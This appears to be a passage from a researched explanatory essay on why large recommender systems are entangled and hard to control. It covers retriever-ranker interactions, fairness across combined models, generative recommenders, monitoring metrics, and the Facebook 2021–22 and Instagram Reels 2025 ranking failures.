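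Sometimes a team doesn't know that anyone else uses its model. Suppose the feed's predictions of likes are twice as high as they should be. The feed team halves them and doubles the weight on likes, so the feed stays the same. But the notifications team has been reading these predictions from a log and alerting users to any video with a predicted chance above 10%. Now far fewer videos pass that threshold, and people who relied on the alerts open the app less often. The notifications system is an undeclared consumer of the feed's predictions. Sculley and colleagues suggest access controls to prevent this, since engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is handy.

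Two systems can even affect each other without exchanging any data directly. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system selects products and another selects reviews. If the reviews improve, people click on different products, and the product system learns from those clicks. *Towards a Technical Debt for AI-based Recommender System* (Moreschini, Coba and Lenarduzzi, 2023) gives the example of Netflix, which personalises both the rows of films and the picture that advertises each film. A more tempting picture could raise a film's clicks, and a row model trained on those clicks could wrongly count them as greater interest in the film. Moreschini and colleagues say these hidden loops have received little research because they are hard to establish. Their own paper doesn't measure any.

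### When a better part makes the whole worse

Suppose an operator is choosing between two retrievers and tests each on 100 users. Each user has one best item in the catalogue. The first retriever includes that item among its candidates for 90 users, and the second does so for 80. The first retriever is better on this test. The operator then connects each one to the same ranker.

| | Users whose best item is among the candidates | How often the ranker then picks it | Users who get their best item |
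|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever 1 | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Retriever 2 | 80 | 90% | 72 |

The worse retriever gives the better system. This may be because the first retriever surrounds the best item with many close imitations that the ranker can't tell apart from it. Or the ranker may have been trained on the second retriever's candidates, and the first one's differ from its training data, in which case retraining might help. With the first retriever, the ranker would have to pick the best item 80% of the time for the two systems to perform equally well. At 85%, the first retriever would give the better system, with about 77 users getting their best item. The right choice of retriever therefore depends on whether the operator compares them before or after the ranker has adapted.

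An A/B test of the whole pipeline would reveal this problem, but a test of retrieval alone would not. Testing whole pipelines takes more tests, though. With five retrievers and four rankers, an operator has nine parts to test separately but 20 retriever-ranker pairs to test together. Using several retrievers at once would add more combinations.

Averaging predictions can produce a similar reversal. If two models of watch time have typical errors of *a* and *b* seconds, and *r* is the correlation between those errors, the typical error of their average is

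½ √(a² + b² + 2rab)

Suppose a system averages the predictions of two models. If each is typically wrong by 10 seconds and their errors are unrelated, the average is wrong by about 7.1 seconds, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a team then reduces the first model's error to 9 seconds by giving it much of the second model's data. If the correlation between the two models' errors rises to 0.6, the error of the average grows to 8.5 seconds. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can make a combined system less accurate in this way.

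### Retrievers that train separately

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, study the relationship between retrieval and ranking mathematically. They divide the value that a recommender loses, which they call regret, into two parts:

Regret = (best item overall − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

The retrievers account for the users lost at retrieval, and the ranker for those lost at ranking. In the example above, the pipeline with the first retriever loses 10 users at retrieval and 27 at ranking, while the pipeline with the second loses 20 at retrieval and 8 at ranking.

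Hron and colleagues prove that a ranker in a two-stage system can train as if it were the whole system and keep its usual guarantee, provided its learning method can handle any set of candidates, even one that an adversary has chosen to mislead it. The same does not hold for retrievers, partly because they get no feedback on the candidates that the ranker discards.

Two simple ways for an operator to train a retriever are to use all the reactions, or only those to items the retriever is allowed to nominate. Hron and colleagues show that either can fail, even with unlimited data. For example, three videos, A, B and C, might be worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One retriever can nominate only A, while another must choose between B and C. The second retriever has a simple model with two inputs. The first input is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The second is 1 for C, −1 for A and 0 for B.

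If *w* is the weight on that second input, the model values C at *w* and A at −*w*. Those predictions pull against each other, because both videos have positive values. Training on all three videos minimises

(1 − w)² + (0.25 + w)²

which gives w = 0.375. The retriever therefore values C at 0.375 and B at 0.5, and it nominates B. The ranker can then show only A or B, so nobody gets C, however good the ranker is. Training on B and C alone would give w = 1 and the right nomination. But in a second example, with four videos, training only on its own videos makes a retriever nominate one worth about 0.17, while training on all of them leads it to the best one, worth 1.

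Hron and colleagues conclude that neither method is certain to do better than random recommendations. Their proof establishes only that regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of recommendations. Regret from random recommendations grows in the same way, but it could still be much larger per recommendation.

The experiments used simple linear models on artificial data and on descriptions of Amazon products. The ranker could use all the information about each item, but each retriever could use only part of it. The two-stage systems did much better than a retriever alone. On the Amazon data, most of the regret came from retrieval when there were few retrievers and from ranking when there were many.

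A good ranker can make up for very poor retrievers. About 10% of the items in the Amazon data earned a reward. Ten retrievers that each picked one item at random from a separate part of the stock would therefore give the ranker at least one rewarded item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 20 would do so about 88% of the time. Testing components separately can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as well as better.

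As a remedy, Hron and colleagues propose training the retrievers together so that each specialises in some of the items. They use a "mixture of experts", in which an extra model learns how much to rely on each retriever for each item. In offline tests on the Amazon data, this method usually put more relevant items in the top five than dividing the items at random did. It did worse in some cases with few training examples or very flexible models. Hron and colleagues had no access to a production system, so they couldn't test the remedy on real users.

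Joint training also makes the retrievers more dependent on one another. If the others have learned to leave sports videos to one specialist, a team can't replace that specialist without checking the effect on sports recommendations. An operator may still prefer joint training because it at least makes the dependence explicit.

### When fairness carries over from the parts to the whole

Some properties of a component's output carry over to the finished feed. If retrieval supplies only videos in languages the user understands, and later stages only reorder or remove candidates, every video in her feed will be in a language she understands. Properties of the set as a whole, such as variety, may not carry over. A retriever can supply a varied set of a hundred videos from which the ranker picks ten about the same football match.

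*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem for fairness between groups, such as authors of different races. In its example, a shop ranks four books by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the predicted rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) if someone clicks.

| | Book 1, non-white author | Book 2, non-white author | Book 3, white author | Book 4, white author |
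|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating after a click | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the shop ranked by either prediction alone, each group would have one book in the top two places and one in the bottom two, which is fair if fairness means equal exposure for the two groups. But multiplying the two predictions puts both white authors at the top, so the shop's ranking fails a fairness test that each model would pass on its own.

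Wang and colleagues also prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. Multiplying two scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Suppose the two groups have the same median log score on each model. Means add, though medians generally don't, and in a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean. If the log scores and their sums are all symmetrically distributed, the two groups will therefore have the same median total, and half of each group will be in the top half of the list.

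In a simulation with 1,000 items per group, one group began with 76% of the exposure and the other with 24%. Correcting both models brought the shares to 48% and 52%. In a second run, items in the disadvantaged group that scored well on one model tended to score badly on the other, and the same correction left the shares at 63% and 37%. Few items in that group scored well on both models, so few could reach the top.

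Results from a large deployed recommender were more encouraging. The system combined one prediction of clicks with two predictions of satisfaction. To test its fairness, the researchers paired clicked items from one group with unclicked items from the other and checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from the first group and 74.1% when it came from the second, a gap of 15.5 percentage points.

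The researchers first adjusted the models' scores on recorded data to see how much the gap would shrink. Later, they retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness.

| Models corrected | Gap after adjusting scores (points) | Gap after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| First satisfaction model only | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Second satisfaction model only | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| All three | 2.2 | 1.3 |

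Correcting each model separately removed most of the unfairness. Wang and colleagues think this worked because most of the models' scores were correlated, unlike those in the book example. Fair models can still combine into an unfair system, but that caused little of the unfairness here.

The results are less encouraging for an operator that can correct only one model. Wang and colleagues recommend adjusting scores first to find out which model to correct. That test ranked the first satisfaction model highest and the second lowest, but retraining gave the opposite order. The two methods were tested on slightly different data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Correcting one model can also increase unfairness if its bias was offsetting an opposite bias in another.

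### More than a thousand models on Instagram

These studies involve a handful of models, but in May 2025 Meta described how it manages more than 1,000 on Instagram. Instagram uses models for the feed, Stories and Reels, and also to choose which comments appear under a post, which notifications are important and whom a user might want to tag. Each of these uses has its own retrieval, early ranking and late ranking stages. Engineers constantly test variations on each stage, and every variation adds to the number of models in use.

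Meta admits that Instagram's staff could not keep up with this growth. Teams kept separate lists of the models they were running, if they kept lists at all. When a model failed, the engineer on duty had to ask its owners what it did and how much it mattered. The engineer could turn off an experiment on a few users, but a main model needed urgent repair.

Meta then built a registry, a shared record of each model's purpose, place in the pipeline and importance. It also automated much of the work of launching a model, and launches rose from a few a week to more than 10 a week. At that rate, about 20 other models would launch during a two-week A/B test.

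A thousand models make 499,500 possible pairs. The great majority surely have no important effect on each other, but if even 1% did, engineers would have about 5,000 relationships to understand. A list of models is a necessary start, because nobody can trace the effects of a model they don't know exists, but it doesn't show which models use another's predictions or which affect each other only through what users do. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool at Google that lets engineers label data sources and then checks what depends on them. Such a tool can find a notifications system that reads the feed's predictions, but it can't find a feedback loop in which models affect each other only through users' clicks.

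### Replacing many models with one

An obvious solution to problems caused by having many models is to use just one. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) argues that merging the stages can give them a common objective and reduce engineering costs. Kuaishou had a particular need for this because, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), hundreds of competing goals for users, creators and the platform affected different stages of its pipeline. More than half of the computing resources used to answer requests went to storing and moving data.

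Kuaishou's answer, OneRec, combines retrieval and ranking in a single generative model. It produces recommendations in a similar way to how a language model writes a sentence, by predicting one piece after another. A separate system first gives each video three codes, from general to specific. The codes have no assigned meanings, but the first might correspond roughly to food, the second to baking and the third to bread. OneRec then uses a user's history to generate the codes of videos to show next.

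By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's two main apps. Kuaishou reports that OneRec increased time spent by 0.54% in one app and 1.24% in the other, and cost 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline. The original paper, *OneRec* (2025), describes generating a whole list of videos at once. That could help with rules about sequences, such as the limit on runs of dieting videos, but the operator would still have to include that limit in the model's training objective.

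*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete replacement at Yandex Music. In an A/B test, one model replaced more than 15 retrievers and two ranking stages, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The model generates candidates and then scores them using the same internal summary of the user's history. More than 90% of the distinct candidates used to train its ranking part come from its own retrieval part. This addresses the problem in the two-retriever example, where the ranker may have received candidates unlike those it was trained on.

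Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from merging the stages. OneRec used ten times as much computation as Kuaishou's earlier model. At Yandex, the ranking part learned from a much larger "teacher" model that had already outperformed the old ranker in a separate test. A conventional pipeline might also have improved with the same resources.

Meta has taken a different approach with advertisements. It uses a very large model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), to train hundreds of other models that choose the ads people see, sometimes through an intermediate layer of specialised models. Meta acknowledges that GEM's predictions can be out of date or poorly suited to a particular model's task by the time they reach it. It therefore adds a component that corrects them using recent data, which resembles the correction cascades that worried Sculley and colleagues. A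 mistake in GEM could also reach hundreds of models at once, although Meta's engineers can correct it at its source.

Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, which launched on Instagram at the end of 2025, ranks ads for users directly. It is about as complex as a large language model, so using it for every request would be expensive. Meta says its software sends each request to the most suitable model, based on the information it has about the user. The operator has to test this routing as well as the models, because a good model can still receive the wrong requests.

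The table shows what each of these systems still needs.

| System | Job of the large model | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Retrieves and ranks videos | A system that assigns codes to videos, and a reward model that guides training |
| Gryphon-v2 | Retrieves and ranks music | Item codes, a teacher model updated daily, and fixed weights for combining predictions |
| GEM | Trains other models | Hundreds of models that select ads, and components that correct GEM's predictions |
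| Adaptive Ranking Model | Ranks ads | Software that decides which model handles each request |

Combining retrieval and ranking removes some dependencies. One team can no longer improve a retriever while another team's ranker stays the same. The operator also has fewer models to retrain and fewer places where staff can insert conflicting goals.

But every recommendation now depends on the codes. OneRec's code system uses captions, speech, images and records of which videos the same people liked. If it gives extreme dieting videos nearly the same codes as ordinary cooking videos, the recommender will find it harder to treat them differently. Changing the codes later would alter the vocabulary the recommender has learned to answer in. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good recommendation. At Yandex, the final score depends on fixed weights, as in an ordinary pipeline.

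Merging retrieval and ranking also moves some of their entanglement inside the model. In Gryphon-v2, learning to generate candidates and learning to rank them both change the shared summary of the user's history, so an adjustment meant to improve retrieval can also affect ranking. Joint training should keep the two better matched, but the operator can no longer restore last week's retrieval while keeping this week's ranking.

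Such a model can also be harder to inspect. Suppose an engineer wants to know why our baking enthusiast never gets the documentary about bread. In a pipeline, the engineer can check whether any retriever nominated it, what the ranker predicted and whether a filter removed it. The engineer can also switch off one retriever at a time to see what each contributes. With a model that generates codes directly, the main evidence is the probability it gave to the documentary's codes, which combines decisions that a pipeline makes separately. Lipkina and colleagues note that these probabilities may be a poor guide to an item's relevance, and that several items can share the same codes. Gryphon-v2 also predicts a separate score for each candidate, so it is easier to inspect than a model that only generates codes.

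Most generative recommenders still cover only part of the pipeline. *TGR* (2026) compares a number of them, including several used only for retrieval or only for ranking. Even a single model for a whole feed would run alongside separate systems for comments, notifications and advertisements, and all of them would still learn from the behaviour of the same users.

### Ordinary software is entangled too

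A software engineer might object that these problems are not specific to recommenders. Banks, airlines and phone networks also run on thousands of programs that depend on one another, often in undocumented ways, and people manage to control them. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that undeclared consumers are an old problem in software. They also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Ordinary software can therefore fail through entanglement too, and this failure was faster and more expensive than most recommender failures.

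Engineers have useful ways to limit entanglement, many of which work for recommenders, so it need not make control impossible. A team can keep a fixed copy of another team's model until it has tested the new version, though the copy will gradually go out of date. It can also restrict who reads its own model's predictions and test the complete system before a release.

But ordinary software has two advantages that recommenders partly lack. First, engineers can trace its dependencies more easily, because standard tools can usually find where one piece of code uses another. Sculley and colleagues point out that similar tools for data are much less common. And no tool that analyzes code can detect that a better picture for a film has changed the clicks another model learns from.

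Second, engineers can usually write down what ordinary software should do. A payroll program should calculate the right tax, and if it does, the program that prints the payslips can rely on it. Sculley and colleagues argue that people use machine learning precisely where they can't express the desired behaviour in code without relying on data. A retriever has no such specification. It can supply the best item to more users than before, keep the same output format, and still make the feed worse because of how the ranker responds.

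So recommenders are harder to divide into parts that teams can safely test alone, but how much harder is an open question. "Changing anything changes everything" is an exaggeration if it means that every change has effects large enough to matter. Wang and colleagues found that correcting models separately worked well in a real system, and Instagram could hardly launch ten models a week if each launch disrupted all the others. Sculley and colleagues write from long experience but give no figures for how often an improvement to one model harmed another. An operator could measure this by regularly testing new models alone and in combination, and publishing how often the two results disagreed.

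## Noticing and tracing a failure in a running system

Operators can't test every combination of models before release, so they also have to notice faults in the running system and repair them quickly. With most software, the worst faults are easy to notice. If a bank's payment service crashes, requests fail and an engineer gets an alert. But a recommender that chooses the wrong videos still answers every request on time and in the right format, so the fault is harder to notice.

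Meta gives the example of an Instagram user who loves golf and doesn't enjoy cooking videos. If the app shows him cooking videos anyway, the share of requests that succeed, which is the usual measure of a service's health, stays at 100%. Staff can't find the fault by opening the app themselves, because each user sees a different feed. The golfer can't tell whether the system has failed for everyone or only misjudged him.

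*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021), a talk by an engineer who ran machine-learning services at Google, describes an invented failure at an online yarn shop. Support staff report that customers have complained about "weird" results for several days, and finance staff report that revenue is down. No automatic alarm has gone off, the model has trained on new data, and the servers show no errors. Engineers compare 100,000 recent searches with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn. The shop's best supplier has almost none left, so the model recommends odd substitutes, even though the software is working as designed. Underwood adds that the quality of a model is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to notice an incident.

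### How Instagram checks its models

Meta's main check on Instagram's models is a measure called model stability. It covers each prediction that a model makes, such as the chance of a like, a comment or a follow, and combines two calculations. One is calibration, which shows whether the model predicts too many or too few actions:

Calibration = predicted click rate / observed click rate

The ideal value is 1. The other calculation, normalised entropy, measures how well the model separates the videos people click from those they don't. It uses the log loss, which for one showing is −ln(q), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what the user then did. If the user clicked, the loss is 0.51 if the model gave a click a 60% chance and 2.30 if it gave a click a 10% chance.

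Normalised entropy = model's average log loss / average log loss from always predicting the observed click rate

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts the average rate for every video scores 1. *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on large recommenders that still uses the measure, notes that scores have no upper limit.

Suppose an app shows ten videos and users click two of them. A good model predicted a 60% chance of a click for each of those two and 10% for each of the other eight. Its average prediction was (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 20%, which matches the observed rate, so its calibration is 1. Its average log loss is (2 × 0.511 + 8 × 0.105) / 10 = 0.186. Always predicting 20% would give a loss of (2 × 1.609 + 8 × 0.223) / 10 = 0.500. The normalised entropy is 0.186 / 0.500, or 0.37. The table compares this model with three worse ones.

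| Model | Prediction for the two clicked videos | Prediction for the other eight | Calibration | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Same for every video | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Half as high as the good model | 30% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Confident about the wrong videos | 10% | 60% for two, 10% for six | 1.0 | 1.41 |

Meta needs both measures because the model that gives high predictions to the wrong videos is perfectly calibrated. The model with halved predictions puts the videos in the same order as the good one, so it would be harmless if clicks alone determined the ranking. But in a weighted sum, halving every click prediction has the same effect as halving the weight on clicks.

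Meta sets a threshold for each measure based on how it behaves over time when a prediction is healthy. If either measure crosses its threshold, Meta counts the prediction as unstable. The model's stability is 1 if all its predictions are stable and 0 otherwise.

This rule is simple enough to apply to every model, and Meta says it has helped teams find problems they had missed. But it is more likely to trigger false alarms for models with many predictions. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of crossing a threshold by accident, a model with three predictions has about a 3% chance of appearing unstable, and one with fifteen, as on X, has about a 14% chance. The score also doesn't show how serious the problem is. If the upper limit for calibration were 1.1, models at 1.11 and 3 would both score 0.

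Uber tracks calibration, entropy and the distribution of scores alongside the speed and availability of its service. It also checks models' input data for faults such as missing values, and can block a new model until engineers resolve a problem.

### What healthy readings can hide

A model can be right on average and badly wrong about a particular group. Suppose it predicts a 10% chance of a click for everyone. The app shows 900 recommendations to adults, who click 99 of them, and 100 to teenagers, who click one. The model's calibration is 1 because it predicted 100 clicks in total and there were 100, even though it predicted ten clicks from teenagers and there was only one.

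*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) describes a method used at Meta to correct such errors. Earlier methods required engineers to list the groups in advance, but MCGrad needs only the relevant facts, such as age and country, and searches for combinations of them where the predictions are wrong. It corrects those predictions, checks for errors the correction introduced elsewhere, and repeats until further rounds stop improving predictions on data it has set aside.

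Hundreds of models at Meta now use MCGrad. In A/B tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed a standard correction on 24. It also reduced log loss for 88.7% of a separate set of more than 120 models. These figures suggest that errors within groups were common, although some of the models may not have been recommenders. MCGrad can only find groups defined by recorded data. For example, it can't find that a model is wrong about users with eating disorders if nobody records which users have one.

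Calibration also covers only the videos that the app showed. If a model wrongly gives our baking enthusiast almost no chance of watching the bread documentary, the app doesn't show it to her, so the calculation doesn't include the mistake.

The feed could still be harmful even if every prediction were correct for every group. Suppose half of the videos that one user gets are about extreme dieting. She finishes 90% of those and 10% of the others, and the model predicts both rates correctly. Its calibration is 1 and its normalised entropy, where lower is better, is 0.47. A second user has broader tastes and finishes half of the videos of each kind. The model predicts this correctly too, but its normalised entropy is 1 because it can't do better than predicting the average. The model therefore scores better for the user with the fixation, and its overall score would improve if the feed narrowed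 other users' tastes in the same way.

Meta designed its model stability metric to measure accuracy, so operators have reason not to rely on it alone. Meta refers readers to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) for an explanation of its choice of measures. *Kunlun* points out that advertising systems use predicted probabilities directly in auctions and in managing budgets. Accurate probabilities are therefore a large part of what the operator of an advertising system needs. The operator of a feed also has to count how often the system shows people material it is supposed to limit, which requires labelling that material first.

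### Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22

Facebook had such labels for misinformation because outside fact-checkers reviewed posts. It was supposed to demote accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation, showing their posts lower in the feed without deleting them. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation. Views of posts by these accounts had risen by as much as 30% worldwide, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which is based on a leaked internal report.

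The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they noticed the problem. They traced the surge to a bug that dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years. During the period that followed, Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and said it had exposed up to half of all views of the News Feed to potential "integrity risks".

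Meta confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. He later added that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for promotion or demotion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, objects that Osborne gave no data to support this.

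Both versions could be true. If the demoted accounts normally received 0.1% of all views (an invented figure), a 30% rise would bring them to 0.13%. Exposure to a potential risk also doesn't mean that half the posts people viewed were harmful. But Osborne's statement about long-term effects doesn't cover what people saw during those months, and neither version includes the number of extra views.

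Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reported that Facebook had boosted views of harmful posts by as much as 30%. The fault could have raised views without boosting anything if it made demotion fail some of the time. If demotion normally halved an account's views, a complete failure would double them, and a 30% rise would mean that demotion failed for about 30% of the showings it should have reduced. This is only an illustration, because Meta hasn't published how strong the demotion was, but an intermittent fault would help to explain why engineers had such trouble tracing it. A change made just before the surge subsided could easily have looked like the fix.

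The case is good evidence that an operator can notice a failure and still take months to trace it. It also shows that a bug can be harmless for years, so even a careful test in 2019 might have found nothing. Meta hasn't said what changed in October 2021. An interaction with another part of the system is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. One incident can't support Carpenter's conclusion that the platform is too big to manage, especially when nobody outside Meta can check how large the incident was.

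Engineers checking only prediction accuracy might well have missed this failure. If the bug affected only demotion, the models could have kept predicting clicks and comments correctly while the final ranking ignored the penalties. The engineers noticed because Facebook was counting views of posts from accounts it had already identified. They would have found it much harder to notice a similar rise in a kind of harmful material that nobody had labelled.

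### Tracing a symptom to a model

Meta (2023) describes HawkEye, a tool that helps engineers find the source of a fault. The engineers start with an unexpected change in an important product metric. HawkEye looks for models whose predictions got worse at about the same time, then compares the timing of the change with when each model received a new snapshot, or saved version. This usually leaves a few suspect snapshots. The engineers then have to work out what went wrong, such as a problem in the training data.

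This should work well when a bad snapshot harms predictions soon after its release. It is less useful when predictions remain accurate, as they may have during the Facebook failure, or when an old fault begins to matter after something else changes. Timing is also weaker evidence when engineers release many things at once. If ten models launched in the week a problem began, several could appear responsible by coincidence.

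Engineers may also disagree about which team should investigate. Underwood describes an unclear boundary at Google between infrastructure faults and faults in the model or its data. Either kind can make recommendations worse, so a drop in quality alone may not show which team is responsible.

Meta now uses an AI agent for some of this work. @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the description of a talk, reports that the agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents in Meta's recommendation systems and cut the time from detecting a problem to limiting its effects by 60%. It also reports that the agent matched senior engineers about 80% of the time, but not who was right in the other cases. The 60% reduction doesn't cover the time before a problem is detected. According to the same description, Meta needed 28 hours and more than 50 engineers to recover from a single configuration change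 in December 2024.

### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels, the app's short videos, full of real violence. One 19-year-old told CBS News that he quickly scrolled past a brutal fight, but the app kept showing him more fights, which became more graphic. Others said they saw videos of people dying. A school counsellor in Utah heard fourth-graders joking about what they had seen.

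Instagram has a control that is supposed to reduce sensitive content, but some users said they saw the violent videos even at its strictest setting, according to NBC Connecticut. The control affects only material that Instagram's automated system has flagged, and that system misses some violent videos. Missed detections can't fully explain what happened, though, because many of the videos carried Instagram's own "sensitive content" label, which means the system had identified the violence and still recommended them.

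Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed an error that made Instagram recommend videos it shouldn't have to some users, but it didn't explain the cause. Duffy (2025) reports in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that a spokesperson said the error was unrelated to Meta's January announcement that it would reduce its automated removal of content. The number of people affected was also unclear, according to Zawya.

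Matthew Furman, the student who ran more than 40 violent pages, noticed that videos he had posted months earlier were suddenly spreading again. He thought Instagram had changed its algorithm, and that his videos benefited because they "will always have the highest retention and engagement". This was a guess, since Furman had no access to Instagram's systems, but it would fit a failed filter. If the ranker had always predicted high engagement for these videos and a later filter had held them back, the filter's failure would have let them through without any change to the predictions.

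The reports show that Instagram widely recommended labelled violent videos and that a setting meant to prevent this failed for some users. They don't show whether the fault was in a model, a filter or a configuration file. Meta announced a fix within about a day, which gives some support to the view that operators can correct obvious failures quickly. But users had already complained in large numbers, and Meta did not say in its statement whether its own monitoring had found the problem first.

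A steady level of violent videos is harder to notice than a sudden increase. Meta called the sudden increase on Instagram on 26 February an error and fixed it. But users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them violence they didn't want both before and after that date, and reporters could still find it easily months later. An alarm triggered by unusual changes would detect the increase but miss the steady level, because that level is its baseline.

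### Whether these were ordinary software faults

Meta described both cases as errors, so they may show only that ordinary faults do more harm on very large platforms. Google's experience supports this reading. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined more than a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most were not mainly about machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) classes 30% as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems, which run across many machines. McGlohon concludes that machine-learning systems are weird, but no weirder than the other systems Google's engineers deal with.

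In 2022, Meta's engineers analysed the company's most serious incidents and attributed more than half to changes in code or configuration (@Scale, 2023). It would therefore be unsurprising if ordinary programming mistakes caused both the Facebook failure and the Instagram error, and Meta has said that one did cause the Facebook failure.

These records contain only the incidents that staff noticed. A crashed server is almost certain to appear in them, but a model that slowly gets worse for a small group may never appear. Machine learning could therefore cause more than 30% of failures, though nobody can tell how much more from these records.

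Even a fault with an ordinary cause can be unusually hard to recognise in a recommender. When views of misinformation rise, engineers have to consider whether the software has failed or whether a war or an election has made people more interested in such posts. The yarn shop had the same difficulty, but in its case the explanation was a change in the world.

The harm from such faults may also be less random than in other software. Facebook demotes some posts because people tend to engage with them. If the demotion fails, a ranking based on engagement will favour many of the posts the company was trying to hold back. The Instagram error would have worked the same way if Furman was right about his videos. Both cases were probably ordinary mistakes in systems where mistakes are hard to recognise and can promote harmful material.

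### Why switching off a main model is not a simple remedy

An engineer can end a failing experiment and send its users back to the main model, but Meta says engineers can't "just turn it off" when the main model fails. The feed still needs something to rank the videos.

A chronological feed is one possible substitute, but it removes protections built into the ranking, such as the quality scores that Facebook's users lost in the 2020 experiment. On Reels, most videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the accounts they do follow may not post enough to fill such a feed.

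The engineers can instead restore an earlier snapshot of the model. Meta says this can give immediate relief, but the snapshot's predictions get worse as it goes out of date. They also have to know which model to restore and find a version without the fault. Going back a month would not have helped Facebook in October 2021, because the bug was already more than a year old.

Replacing one main model with another can take a long time. Meta describes a case where a new model needs 500 running copies and there isn't enough spare capacity for all of them. Engineers used to start about 20% of the copies, move 20% of users' requests to them, shut down 20% of the old copies to free their machines, and repeat. If the new model then turned out to need too much computing power, reversing the change took hours at each stage. Meta has since automated the process and now estimates in advance how much computing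 power a model will need. This should prevent many failed launches, but an operator still needs enough machines to run both versions during the switch.

Restoring the software also doesn't undo what happened while it was faulty. Furman said that his page "deadshootingcrew" grew more than any of his others on the day of the Instagram error. In June, four months after Meta announced its fix, that page had about 800,000 followers.

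## What users, operators and regulators can change

Users can press "not interested", refresh the feed, change a setting or leave the app, but they can't repair a faulty model. Operators can change the weights, limit repetition and plan for effects that take months to appear. Regulators can order operators to take some of these steps. These measures give control only to the extent that someone can specify what the feed should do, check whether it does, and change it without causing new problems.

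### Buttons and settings

In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for the largest platforms, published preliminary findings about TikTok's main feed, For You. Commission officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Commission believes that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something.

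A "not interested" button can work at first and then stop. Suppose a feed scores each subject by how many seconds a user usually watches, so dieting gets 40 and baking gets 25. Pressing the button takes 20 off the score for dieting, but this penalty halves every week as newer data replace it. Dieting drops to 20, so baking comes first. Three days later the penalty has shrunk to just under 15, and dieting is back on top. The operator could make the penalty permanent, but then a single press in a bad mood would still affect the user's feed years later.

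Even a "not interested" button that keeps working gives a user limited control. She can't use it to say whether she objects to the video, its creator or the whole subject, or to ask for at most three dieting videos a day. She also can't tell whether it worked, since she might see fewer dieting videos the next day only because the trend has passed.

An operator could find out whether a tool works by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't have it. But TikTok's 2025 risk report measures such tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effects, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Adoption doesn't show whether a tool works, because millions of people could adopt one that has no effect.

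EU law also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, meaning one that doesn't use personal data to infer a person's interests. Reportedly, only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. That figure comes from an unnamed EU official in a POLITICO article. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* and Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) both repeat it from that article, so the three reports amount to one source.

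Only 0.2% of users use the non-personalised feed. The rest may prefer the personalised one, not know the setting exists, or find a short-video app dull without personalisation, and the figure doesn't show which reason matters most. In the field experiment on X, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed. They were a recruited sample on a different kind of app, so the two figures aren't really comparable, but they do suggest that such low use isn't inevitable. As long as use stays at 0.2%, even a perfect alternative feed would not affect the other 99.8% of users.

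### Weights and limits on repetition

Operators can change the feed for everyone, including people who never open the settings. They can change a ranking weight quickly, but a heavier penalty for "not interested" mainly helps the few people who press that button, and it doesn't limit how many similar videos someone gets in a row.

TikTok uses a measure it calls dispersion. As Isola describes it, the software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that don't break TikTok's rules but may become a problem if someone watches them repeatedly. TikTok doesn't say in its risk report how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its risk tolerance based on the latest information.

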